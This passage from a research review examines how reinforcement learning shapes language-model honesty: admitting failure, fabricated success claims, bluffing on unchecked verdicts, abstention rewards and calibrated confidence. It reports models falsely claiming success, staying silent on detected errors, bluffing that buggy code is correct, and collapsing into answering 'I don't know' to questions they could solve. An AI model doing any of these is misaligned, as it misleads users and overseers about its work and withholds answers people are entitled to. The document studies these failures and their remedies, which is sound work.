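These results give little evidence that the correctness reward taught the models to hide their failures. Average disclosure in the 1.5B model fell only slightly, from 67.7% before reinforcement learning to 62.8% after it. Ten of the runs ended above the starting rate and ten below. The small drop may be partly an artefact, because Feng and colleagues chose the 20 test puzzles from those on which the starting model had failed and admitted it, which tends to raise the starting model's measured disclosure rate. The wide spread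 across runs doesn't depend on that choice, since disclosure also ranged from 12% to 88% on the other 80 puzzles in the original set of 100.

How GRPO assigns credit helps explain the result. When some answers in a group are right, all the wrong ones get the same negative advantage, so training discourages them whether they end in an admission, silence or a false claim of success. In the simplest case these effects cancel out on average, and which ending becomes more common depends on chance.

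To test whether the negative advantage was suppressing admissions, the researchers exempted the words of the failure report from it. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, this raised disclosure by 19 percentage points on average. In three larger experiments, with 15 to 20 pairs each, they detected no effect on average disclosure or its spread.

Honesty can still disappear under a reward that doesn't constrain it. When the researchers continued three of the 1.5B runs to 600 steps, disclosure ended at 3.9%, 0% and 0%, or between 10% and 22% by the broadest definition. In five 7B runs also continued to 600 steps, disclosure still ranged from 0% to 91.8%. These runs are too few to establish a trend, but they mean the stable average at 300 steps may not last.

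### How small differences change the outcome

Changing the random seed changes many things at once, so Feng and colleagues also made much smaller changes. They kept the seed and the data fixed and varied only how they divided each batch of answers for processing. This would not affect the training updates in exact arithmetic, but computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a very slightly different total. Across six ways of dividing the batch, the final disclosure rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%, while the solve rate stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. Repeating a run with identical settings reproduced it exactly.

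The outcome also isn't settled early in training. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the randomness in the model's sampled answers. By step 300, disclosure ranged from 11.2% to 88.0% across the ten continuations. This was the widest range in eight such tests. The typical spread was considerably smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

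A further experiment suggests that this instability has little to do with honesty itself. The researchers added "Thanks for the question." to a random half of the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. Nothing in a puzzle indicated whether the phrase should appear, and the reward did not depend on it. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the phrase ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. The researchers then taught the model to use the phrase when the prompt ended in "Marker: A" and to omit it when the prompt ended in "Marker: B". The reward still did not depend on the phrase, but 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 300.

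A behaviour can therefore survive training that never rewards it if the model has learned a clear rule for when to produce it. Admitting failure is harder to tie to such a rule because the cue is the failure, which the model has to detect by checking its own work.

A single training run is weak evidence about a training recipe. Two models trained with the same recipe may be equally accurate, yet one may report nearly all its failures and the other only a few.

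### Missed errors and hidden errors

When a model gives a wrong answer without reporting a problem, it may have made an honest mistake and not noticed. It may also have detected the failure and presented the answer as a solution anyway, which would be fabrication. Feng and colleagues can't tell which happened in their runs, but they did separate some of the steps that an admission requires: checking the answer, reaching a point where a report could begin, starting the report and completing it.

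In Countdown, the models nearly always reached a point where they could have reported failure, and the differences between runs arose after that point. In the examples the 1.5B model had learned from, failure reports began with a new paragraph. The researchers therefore cut off failed attempts at the end of the last calculation, inserted a paragraph break and let the model continue. In the main setting, this raised the average admission rate from 71% to 83% and roughly halved the spread between runs. Restarting at the same point without the break raised the rate only to 76%.

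When the researchers also inserted a message saying that a checker had found the attempt incorrect, admissions became no more consistent and, in most settings, no more frequent. Supplying the first two words of the usual report raised admissions by 14 percentage points over the paragraph break alone. In two 7B runs that rarely admitted failure, supplying enough of the report's opening led to a full admission at least 97% of the time.

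A model given the opening words of an admission may complete the sentence only because such sentences usually continue that way, so this isn't clear evidence that the models knew they had failed and needed only a prompt to say so. The inserted verdict is also a poor substitute for the model's own recognition of an error, so its weak effect doesn't show that the model had already recognized the error. On a different task, filling in small number grids, the models seemed to be missing the checking step. They seldom checked their grids or concluded that they were wrong until the researchers added examples of checking to the training data.

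Evidence from unanswerable questions suggests that some models detect a problem but don't report it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their written reasoning than in their final answers, which were often definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Neither finding concerns the Countdown runs, where the silent failures could be of either kind.

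### Keeping the model close to its starting point

The most direct way to preserve admissions of failure is to reward them, for instance by asking the model for a separate confession after its answer. Feng and colleagues found that a direct reward could increase or restore admissions as long as the model still made some. In programming tasks where admissions had vanished from the model's answers, the reward had nothing to reinforce.

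They concentrated on a method that doesn't require anyone to define or score honesty. During training, they kept a frozen copy of the starting model and penalised the new model for drifting away from it, but only on answers that were wrong and in the correct format. For each fragment of text in such an answer, the penalty is proportional to

e^r − r − 1, where r = ln(starting model's probability / new model's probability)

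The penalty is zero when the two models assign the fragment the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. If the starting model assigned a fragment a 40% chance and the new model assigns it 20%, r is about 0.69 and the expression equals about 0.31. Correct answers carry no penalty, so the model can still change how it solves puzzles when it succeeds.

In the 1.5B Countdown runs, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.189 to 0.089 and lowered the solve rate by 6 percentage points. Part of the extra consistency came from slower learning. However, ordinary models from earlier in training that solved about as many puzzles as the penalised ones had a standard deviation of 0.139, so slower learning doesn't explain the whole reduction. On the shortest-path task, the penalty reduced the spread by about 70% and lowered the solve rate by 8 percentage points.

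The penalty works by holding the model near its starting behaviour, so it also preserves any dishonest habits the model started with. At 1.5B, models trained with the penalty still falsely claimed success in an average of 18% of failures. The results were better at 7B, where false claims fell from 27% to 14% and silent wrong answers from 21% to 2%. Average disclosure at 7B was 80% with the penalty and 32% without it, which suggests that ordinary training had lowered disclosure, unlike in the 1.5B runs. The solve rate at 7B also rose by 7 points, though the 7B results come from a single combination of model and task.

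The accuracy loss at 1.5B may be hard to avoid. Applying the penalty only to the few words around the failure report had no detectable effect on the spread. Applying it only to the failed reasoning before the report worked about as well as applying it to the whole answer, and reduced accuracy about as much. The model had to change that reasoning to improve, but the reasoning had to stay stable for admissions to survive.

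### Training on false conclusions

Outcome-only training sometimes reinforces false statements, for instance when an answer key is wrong. A model trained on enough falsehoods might become dishonest in general. Researchers tested a version of this concern by training Qwen2.5-32B on matched sets of examples with true and false conclusions.

The researchers gave the model 400 blog posts and told it to reason to a firm conclusion about each author's gender. It was right about 284 and wrong about the other 116 (29%). They trained one copy of the model on its correct answers and another on its incorrect ones. For a more closely matched comparison, they trained two more copies on the 284 correct pieces of reasoning, but reversed the final answers in one copy's training data, so that the reasoning pointed to one gender and the conclusion named the other.

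They then tested the copies on unrelated topics, including 90 questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Training made all four copies about 14 percentage points less likely to adopt the government's framing, whether the conclusions they had learned from were true or false. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 3 27B.

Many of the wrong guesses were probably honest mistakes, which would not teach the model dishonesty. The researchers therefore also collected false answers that came with persuasive arguments and used a linear probe to look for signs that the model had the right information. On 34 such answers, the probe recovered the author's true gender 74% of the time. Training on these answers was the only condition that increased the government's framing, but it had no effect on a test of lying under pressure.

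Training on false conclusions alone therefore seems to be a weak way to teach a model general dishonesty. However, the main comparisons trained models by imitation, and a model gains nothing from wrongly guessing a blogger's gender, so these results are weak evidence of what a model would learn if it repeatedly earned reward for claims nobody checks.

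## Training runs that also reward abstention or stated confidence

Developers can design an outcome-only reward that scores abstentions differently from wrong answers. They can also have the model state its confidence as a number and score that along with its answer. Both rewards still depend only on the model's output and a reference answer.

### A separate score for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scheme described earlier with a penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%.

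In the earlier group of eight attempts at the politician's birthday, the model abstains four times, gives three wrong dates and guesses the right one once. Under the binary reward, each abstention gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as a wrong date. Under the three-way reward, the group's average score is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.66, so each abstention gets +0.38, each wrong date −1.13 and the lucky date +1.89. In general, an abstention's advantage is positive when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and negative when it contains more right ones.

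The researchers trained the models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages from a search. They prompted the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and another language model graded the replies against reference answers. They tested the models on CRAG and on three collections not used in training: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Questions in the last two require combining several facts. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions.

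| Test set | Binary reward: right / wrong / abstained | Three-way reward: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| Natural Questions | 59.5 / 40.5 / 0.0 | 53.7 / 24.9 / 21.4 |
| HotpotQA | 62.9 / 37.0 / 0.1 | 52.3 / 14.9 / 32.8 |
| MuSiQue | 26.1 / 73.7 / 0.2 | 15.0 / 15.9 / 69.1 |
| Average | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

The model trained with the binary reward almost never abstained, despite the instruction. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by 29 percentage points and right answers by 8. If both models could answer roughly the same questions correctly, about a fifth of the abstentions replaced right answers. That is well below the 50% at which answering breaks even, so abstaining was the better choice on average. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the three-way model abstained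 on 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the binary model got nearly all of them wrong.

The model abstained more often when abstaining scored higher. A score of −0.5 for abstaining lowers the threshold for answering to a 25% chance of being right, and the model abstained on 15% of CRAG questions. A score of 0.5 raises the threshold to 75%, and it abstained on 34%. Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This didn't help, which they attribute to the labels going out of date as the model changed.

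These studies count every wrong answer as a hallucination, so their figures combine honest mistakes with fabrications. Rewarding abstention or stated confidence should mainly remove guesses, but the totals can't confirm this.

### Abstaining too often

The same reward can make a model abstain far more than it should. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions. The trained model abstained on 83% of the test questions and got 12% right, compared with 23% before training and 37% after training with a binary reward. In one setting with small training batches, a Llama model soon abstained on every question, at which point all the attempts in a group score the same and learning stops.

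Gao and colleagues trace the problem to early training, when most of the groups that affect abstention contain only abstentions and wrong answers. Abstaining gets a positive advantage in all of those groups, so the model can learn to abstain in general before it learns to give more right answers.

A poor grader can have a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced their grading model with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. This was probably because the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so answering earned less reward than it should have.

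Abstention can also spread from questions the model can't answer to ones it can. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified training setup in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They assume that answering every question would lose points on average and that the decision to answer depends partly on a tendency shared across questions. Penalties on the hard questions then lower that shared tendency. Many developers penalise a model for drifting from its starting behaviour, but in this setting the usual form of that penalty loses its effect as the model approaches total abstention.

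They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In control runs where the hard questions contributed no reward, the median stayed at 100%. A single run with a 7B model collapsed too and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers chose the mix of questions to meet their conditions, so the experiment shows that such a collapse can happen but not how common it is. They suggest that *TruthRL* avoided it because its training questions probably didn't meet those conditions.

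Such a model fabricates no answers, but it isn't honest either. Yang and colleagues' definition of honesty also requires a model to answer what it knows, and a model that would be right 95% of the time misreports what it knows when it says "I don't know."

Several methods try to prevent this by adjusting the reward for abstention. Gao and colleagues score an abstention as 1 if every answer in the group is wrong and −1 if at least one is right. They first train the model to answer better, using a binary reward on half of the questions. On Natural Questions, their Llama model got 43% right and 17% wrong, compared with 35% right and 12% wrong under the fixed three-way reward. But a single lucky guess is enough for the method to treat a question as known and penalise every abstention in the group. *TIAR* (2026) adapts the training signal for abstention to the difficulty of the question. *To Answer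 or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that use a search engine, changes the reward for abstaining during training whenever the model abstains too much or too little.

### Problems with one missing link

Training can collapse into abstention even when abstaining is the correct answer to half of the problems. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of problems that require no outside knowledge. The algebra problems give equations linking the prices of 15 restaurant dishes and ask for the price of one. Solving a problem means following a chain of 5 to 14 equations while ignoring irrelevant ones. In half of the problems, the researchers deleted one equation from the chain, so the price can't be worked out and the right answer is "Unknown". The second set asks whether a conclusion follows from a chain of logical rules. The researchers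 broke half of these chains by removing or altering a premise, or by altering a conclusion.

Three small Qwen models trained with GRPO all ended up replying "Unknown" to every algebra problem, which is right for every broken problem and wrong for every intact one. Before training, the models had solved fewer than 1% of the intact problems, so "Unknown" was almost the only reply that earned a reward. On the yes-or-no logic problems, the models reached 50%, 61% and 78% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

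The researchers' remedy, ANCHOR, adds a complete correct derivation to every group, as though the model had written it, so training always has a success to reinforce. With this change, Qwen3-1.7B got 99% of both the intact and the broken algebra problems right. The other two models recognised more than 90% of the broken problems but solved only 39% and 23% of the intact ones.

Training first on easier problems with five dishes also helped, bringing two of the models to 94% and 97% overall accuracy, but the smallest model still always replied "Unknown". The method was sensitive to the choice of easy problems, since starting with eight dishes was already too hard for the 3B model.

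Both remedies make answering worthwhile by getting the model to solve some of the intact problems. ANCHOR does this by supplying correct reasoning as well as a score, so it goes beyond outcome-only training. As in Song and colleagues' experiments, the labels reflect whether a problem has an answer, not whether the model can solve it.

### Training with a stated threshold

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow a threshold stated in the question, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. An earlier attempt had produced a model that behaved the same at every threshold, a failure that He, He and colleagues attribute to GRPO.

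Suppose a group contains four abstentions and four wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the average score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such groups were rare.

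Che and colleagues find that when a model abstains so often that a group contains at most one answer, GRPO trains it as though the penalty for a wrong answer were 1, whatever penalty the developer set. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 to get a 90% confidence threshold may therefore get a 50% one.

He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation and rescaled the rewards so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate training. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the *TruthRL* reward or the earlier method barely changed as the threshold rose. The new model was still overconfident at the top of the range, where its accuracy fell short of the 90% target.

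### Scoring a stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer every question and then state a number q between 0 and 1, its probability that the answer is right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap is known as the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecaster's probabilities are. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

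If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

Suppose p is 0.3. Stating 0.3 then earns 0.09 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.4.

The researchers' Theorem 1 has two parts, both of which follow from this formula. First, whatever answer the model gives, its average reward is highest when q equals p, because the squared gap is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best average score. Second, when the model states the true probability, its average reward is p², so the answer most likely to be right earns the most on average.

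The second part depends on the reward for correctness. With only the squared-gap penalty, a model that gave its best answer and truthfully stated 0.3 confidence would lose 0.21 on average, while a model that deliberately answered wrong and stated 0 confidence would lose nothing. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the average reward for the sincere attempt to 0.09, while the deliberate error still gets 0.

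For this to work at every level of confidence, the scoring rule must be bounded. At low confidence, the rule penalises a right answer more than a wrong one, and the difference must never exceed the reward for correctness. With the squared gap, the difference is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalises a right answer by −ln q and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q), so the difference grows without limit as q approaches 0. If p is 0.3 under this rule, the sincere attempt averages 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the deliberate error scores higher. A larger reward for correctness would fix this example, but for any fixed reward the problem returns when p is small enough.

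Che and colleagues add that a reward of exactly 1 for correctness gives little incentive to improve on very hard questions. The average reward is p², where p is the chance of success, so raising p from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01. They recommend giving correctness more weight. They also favour having the model answer everything during training and using its confidence afterwards to decide which answers to withhold. On the mix of questions that had made their 1.5B models stop answering, this approach caused no collapse, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from the model's activations with a linear probe, so they didn't test confidence stated in words.

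### Results for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs per question but left out one needed paragraph in a third of cases and both in another third, so the model often lacked the evidence. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. For comparison, they trained the same model with a correctness reward alone (RLVR) and asked for its confidence afterwards.

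Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping answers by stated confidence. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
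| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model that always claimed to be 100% confident would get the RLVR figures. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other tests, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for RLVR and 0.40 for the untrained model. The researchers acknowledge that an average gap of 21 percentage points is still large, and they found that the model sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with high confidence in each.

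The RLCR model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating q, but most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from the reward. Prompting the RLVR model to write such an analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Good averages and single errors

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has no calibration error, yet its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, observed a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the RLCR reward. The model's calibration error fell, but its AUROC didn't improve. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence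 was only 10% lower.

They attribute this to the model's behaviour before training, when it stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that the model sometimes states, so the model mostly shifted between a few high values. Theorem 1 describes the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach. Wang and colleagues improved both measures by first training the model to imitate answers with a wide range of confidence levels.

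When this kind of training works, it separates knowing from guessing across many questions. Suppose a model firmly recalls some birthdays, 90% of them correctly, and can only invent the rest. Stating 0.9 confidence gives an average reward of 0.81 for the recalled dates but about −0.8 for the invented ones. The model does better by stating almost no confidence in the invented dates, and a date presented that way is no longer a fabrication.

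However, no single score shows whether an error was an honest mistake or a fabrication. A wrong date stated with 90% confidence loses 0.81 whether the model learned that date in training or made it up.

The reward's target also differs slightly from honesty. The reward favours confidence that matches how often the answers are right, whereas an honest model states the confidence that its own information supports. The two differ when that information is misleading, as when the training text repeats a popular misconception. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) treats them as separate goals, with one reward for stating the model's own confidence and another for matching the facts. The first reward requires an estimate of the model's own confidence, which a reference answer can't provide.

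A stated confidence also doesn't cover claims that the grader doesn't check, such as the invented search of a parish register. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is poorly suited to long answers.

RLCR doesn't grade the model's written analyses of its uncertainty, since the reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence. A model that Damani and colleagues trained with RLCR on mathematics had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, but its analyses stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps of the solution. To improve the analyses, the researchers first had the model imitate ones written by DeepSeek-R1. This version was better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% without the imitation stage.

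## A measured threshold for when training produces bluffing

Some claims have no reference answer, so training can only reward them without checking them. A model may then learn to bluff, that is, to make such a claim when it is false. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov varied the payoffs for an unchecked claim and for a checked alternative to see which the model learned to prefer. They found that two payoffs and one success rate, all known before training, largely predict the outcome.

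### Two tasks with an unchecked claim

In the code task, the model sees a Python function and a description of what it should do, then answers "correct" or "buggy". A "buggy" answer must include a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. Testing can prove that a function is buggy but not that it is correct, so a "correct" answer receives a fixed reward, b, without being checked. A "buggy" answer receives r if the counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't.

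The researchers made buggy versions of functions from MBPP, a collection of basic programming problems, by changing each function in one place. One function finds a term of an arithmetic progression by adding (n − 1) × d to the first term, and its buggy version adds (n − 2) × d. If the progression starts at 1 and rises by 2, the fifth term should be 9, but the buggy version gives 7, so this input is a valid counterexample. Hidden tests would catch all these bugs, but the reward ignores the tests so that each buggy function stands in for one whose bug the tests would miss.

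A bluff in this sense can be an honest mistake, because the model may not have noticed the bug. Before reinforcement learning, one of the models labeled the faulty progression function correct in its most probable answer but found a valid counterexample in 3 of 8 sampled answers. The researchers define honesty as the share of buggy functions that the model labels buggy, which can't separate bugs the model missed from bugs it noticed but didn't report. The model also has no way to report that it looked for a bug and found none.

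For a more controlled version of the task, the researchers used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle gives facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. For example, if A and B are facts, one rule derives C from A and B, and another derives D from C, then D is derivable. If the second rule instead requires F, which nothing establishes, D is not derivable. The real puzzles involve 20 statements, and the researchers made each underivable puzzle by changing one rule in a derivable one.

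The model must support "derivable" with a proof, and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow from the facts. A program can check both. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, r for a valid list, and 0 for an invalid list. Answering "derivable" without a valid proof still gets a reward of b, to imitate the code task. The model bluffs when it calls an underivable puzzle derivable.

This reward is deliberately flawed. When the reward went only to valid proofs and lists, the models gave the right verdict on 90% to 99.5% of underivable puzzles throughout training. A developer who can check both verdicts should do so, and the results matter mainly for claims that a grader can't check.

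### When a bluff earns more than an attempt

Let p be the chance that the model's counterexample is valid when it offers one. On a buggy function, the answer "correct" always earns b, while an attempt to demonstrate the bug earns pr on average. GRPO therefore favours bluffing when b is greater than pr and attempting when pr is greater than b. Honesty should therefore survive when

pr / b > 1

On the harder Datalog puzzles, which have proofs three levels deep, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model produced a valid list in 66% of its attempts before reinforcement learning (p = 0.66). With b = 0.6 and r = 0.831, r/b is 1.39 and pr/b is 0.92. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff earns 0.6 and each attempt earns about 0.55 on average, so the average advantage is about +0.025 for the bluffs and −0.025 for the attempts.

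This small difference was enough to change the model's behaviour. At the start, it correctly identified 94% of underivable puzzles. In three training runs, that share fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40, and it was still only 20% to 47% at step 160.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a version of the model already trained with rewards only for valid proofs and lists. Its success rate was 0.77, so the same payoffs gave a pr/b of 1.07, and an attempt earned about 0.64 on average. All three runs stayed honest, ending at 78% to 82%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the success rate, because the earlier training had also made the model more settled in its answers to derivable puzzles, and that protects honesty too.

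The rule has the same form as the earlier confidence threshold for abstaining, except that here bluffing earns the guaranteed score. The Datalog and code experiments also use a success rate that a program can measure, so the prediction doesn't depend on how accurately the model estimates its own chance of success.

The calculation assumes a form of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Dividing gives extra weight to groups whose scores are close together. For the easier Datalog puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that it would lower the threshold from 1 to about 0.77, the point at which r equals b. They didn't train a model this way, so a developer who uses standard GRPO can't assume the threshold is 1.

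### Results in seven conditions

The researchers tested the rule on two levels of Datalog puzzle, each with and without the earlier training, and on two code models. They also tested it on school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. They judged that honesty had survived if the model still gave the honest verdict in at least 60% of the relevant cases at the last evaluation, and that it had collapsed if the model did so in at most 20%. In the mathematics task, where abstaining earns the guaranteed payoff, they measured the share of problems the model still answered.

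The table gives the closest values of pr/b on either side of the change from collapse to survival, with p measured before reinforcement learning.

| Condition | p | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, after earlier training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, after earlier training | 0.77 | no collapse observed | 1.07 |
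| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. This is good support for a rule with no fitted constants, though many figures in the last two columns are each based on a single run. The evidence from code is particularly inconclusive because runs at 1.25 and 1.6 ended with the models finding 39% to 58% of the bugs, which counts as neither survival nor collapse.

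In the mathematics task, collapse means the model claims ignorance when it could have answered. At its starting accuracy of 70.1%, the threshold is a penalty of 2.34. With a penalty four times as large, the model ended two runs abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. This resembles the excessive abstention in the experiments with *TruthRL*'s reward. But with a penalty only a quarter above the threshold, the model still answered 94% of problems, because training raised its accuracy past about 75%, the level above which answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

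### Why some runs recover

A run that starts below the threshold can still avoid bluffing if the model gets better at proving the honest answer before it stops trying. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a random reward. On underivable puzzles, the model received r for an "underivable" verdict with a fixed probability equal to its starting success rate. Both rewards had the same average per attempt at first, but only the checker's could rise as the model's attempts improved.

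On the two-level puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell to lows between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. The model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised pr/b to about 1.06. All four runs with the lottery ended at 1% or less.

Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every run with the lottery collapsed, while five of the runs with the checker survived and two ended between survival and collapse. The success rate rose mostly because answers improved, not because the model chose easier puzzles. By the end of the 0.95 runs, the share of valid attempts had risen by 12 percentage points, and the choice of puzzles explains only about one of those points.

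The checker can't prevent collapse in a model that starts too far below the threshold. At 0.80, bluffs displaced the attempts before the attempts could improve much, and every run collapsed. At 0.93, one of two runs survived, though the two looked almost the same for the first 30 steps. A simulation of the process estimated the chance of survival at 0.93 as 15% to 59%, depending on how it represented the training updates. Before the runs on the three-level puzzles at 0.92 finished, the researchers recorded a prediction that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived.

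A collapse can become permanent because training can't reinforce attempts the model no longer makes. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the related result that as a model approaches certainty in one kind of outcome, the average training update shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others.

They studied the opposite problem, in which the model gets a guaranteed reward for a safe fallback that the developer wants it to use when it would otherwise fail. In one task, a small neural network could solve a maze or retreat to a safe square. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the network soon retreated every time if retreating earned 0.4, but almost never if it earned 0.1.

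Their remedy is to maximise

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly training should favour the fallback over an error. The logarithms keep the update from vanishing when the model almost always retreats or fails. On AIME competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way made errors on 8.9% of attempts when told to be careful, compared with 79.1% when told always to answer, and its success rate was only about 3 percentage points lower. But this method requires a grader that can recognise errors. A bluff about a buggy function would count as a success, so the method would reinforce it.

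### Why honesty can fall before it rises

Runs that start just above the threshold often move towards bluffing at first because half of the training data consists of correct functions. Rewarding the model for calling these functions "correct" also makes it more likely to bluff by calling buggy functions "correct".

Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition for the direction of a single training step. Honesty on the buggy functions rises if

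p̃r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒ × c) / (Wₜ × b)

Here Wₜ measures how undecided the model is about the buggy functions, and Wₒ how undecided it is about the correct ones. Each function adds h(1 − h) to its total, where h is the probability that the model says "buggy". This value is greatest when both verdicts are equally likely and zero when the model always gives the same verdict, because a group then contains no differing verdicts to compare. The symbol p̃ is the success rate averaged with the same weights, and c is how much more reward the right verdict gets than the wrong one on correct functions. The coupling, s, compares how strongly updates from correct functions and updates from other buggy functions change the verdict on a buggy function.

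For the Qwen code model, Wₒ/Wₜ was 1.04 before reinforcement learning, s was 0.89, and c equals b in this task, so κ was about 0.92. Using the ordinary success rate, pr/b would have to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step. As the model learns to recognise the correct functions more reliably, Wₒ shrinks and κ falls towards zero. The simple threshold of 1 then applies, as long as the model still makes some attempts.

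Performance in these runs dropped early in training and then recovered at least partly. At a pr/b of 1.25, the Qwen code model found 66% of bugs before training, 26% at step 10, none at step 30 and 39% by step 100. The dip was milder on the two-level Datalog puzzles. At pr/b values of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% at the first evaluations, then rose to at least 94%. A developer who stopped one of the code runs early would wrongly conclude that the reward teaches bluffing permanently.

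To test the explanation, the researchers removed the correct functions from training. The Qwen code model then called 92% of buggy functions buggy at step 10 and all of them by step 20, but by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy. This was a single run, but it supports the idea that the correct functions cause the dip, and shows that they also keep the model from calling correct code buggy.

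### Paying too much for honesty

Reinforcing "buggy" on faulty functions also makes that verdict more likely on correct ones, so a larger reward for valid counterexamples can do harm that the simple threshold leaves out. From the couplings they measured before training, the researchers predicted that this push towards "buggy" would outweigh the rewards for recognising correct functions once pr/b passed about 2.2.

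The table shows both code models' verdicts at the last evaluation of each run. "Bugs found" is the share of buggy functions that the model called buggy, and "correct recognised" is the share of correct functions that it called correct.

| pr/b | Qwen: bugs found | Qwen: correct recognised | Phi: bugs found | Phi: correct recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
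| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

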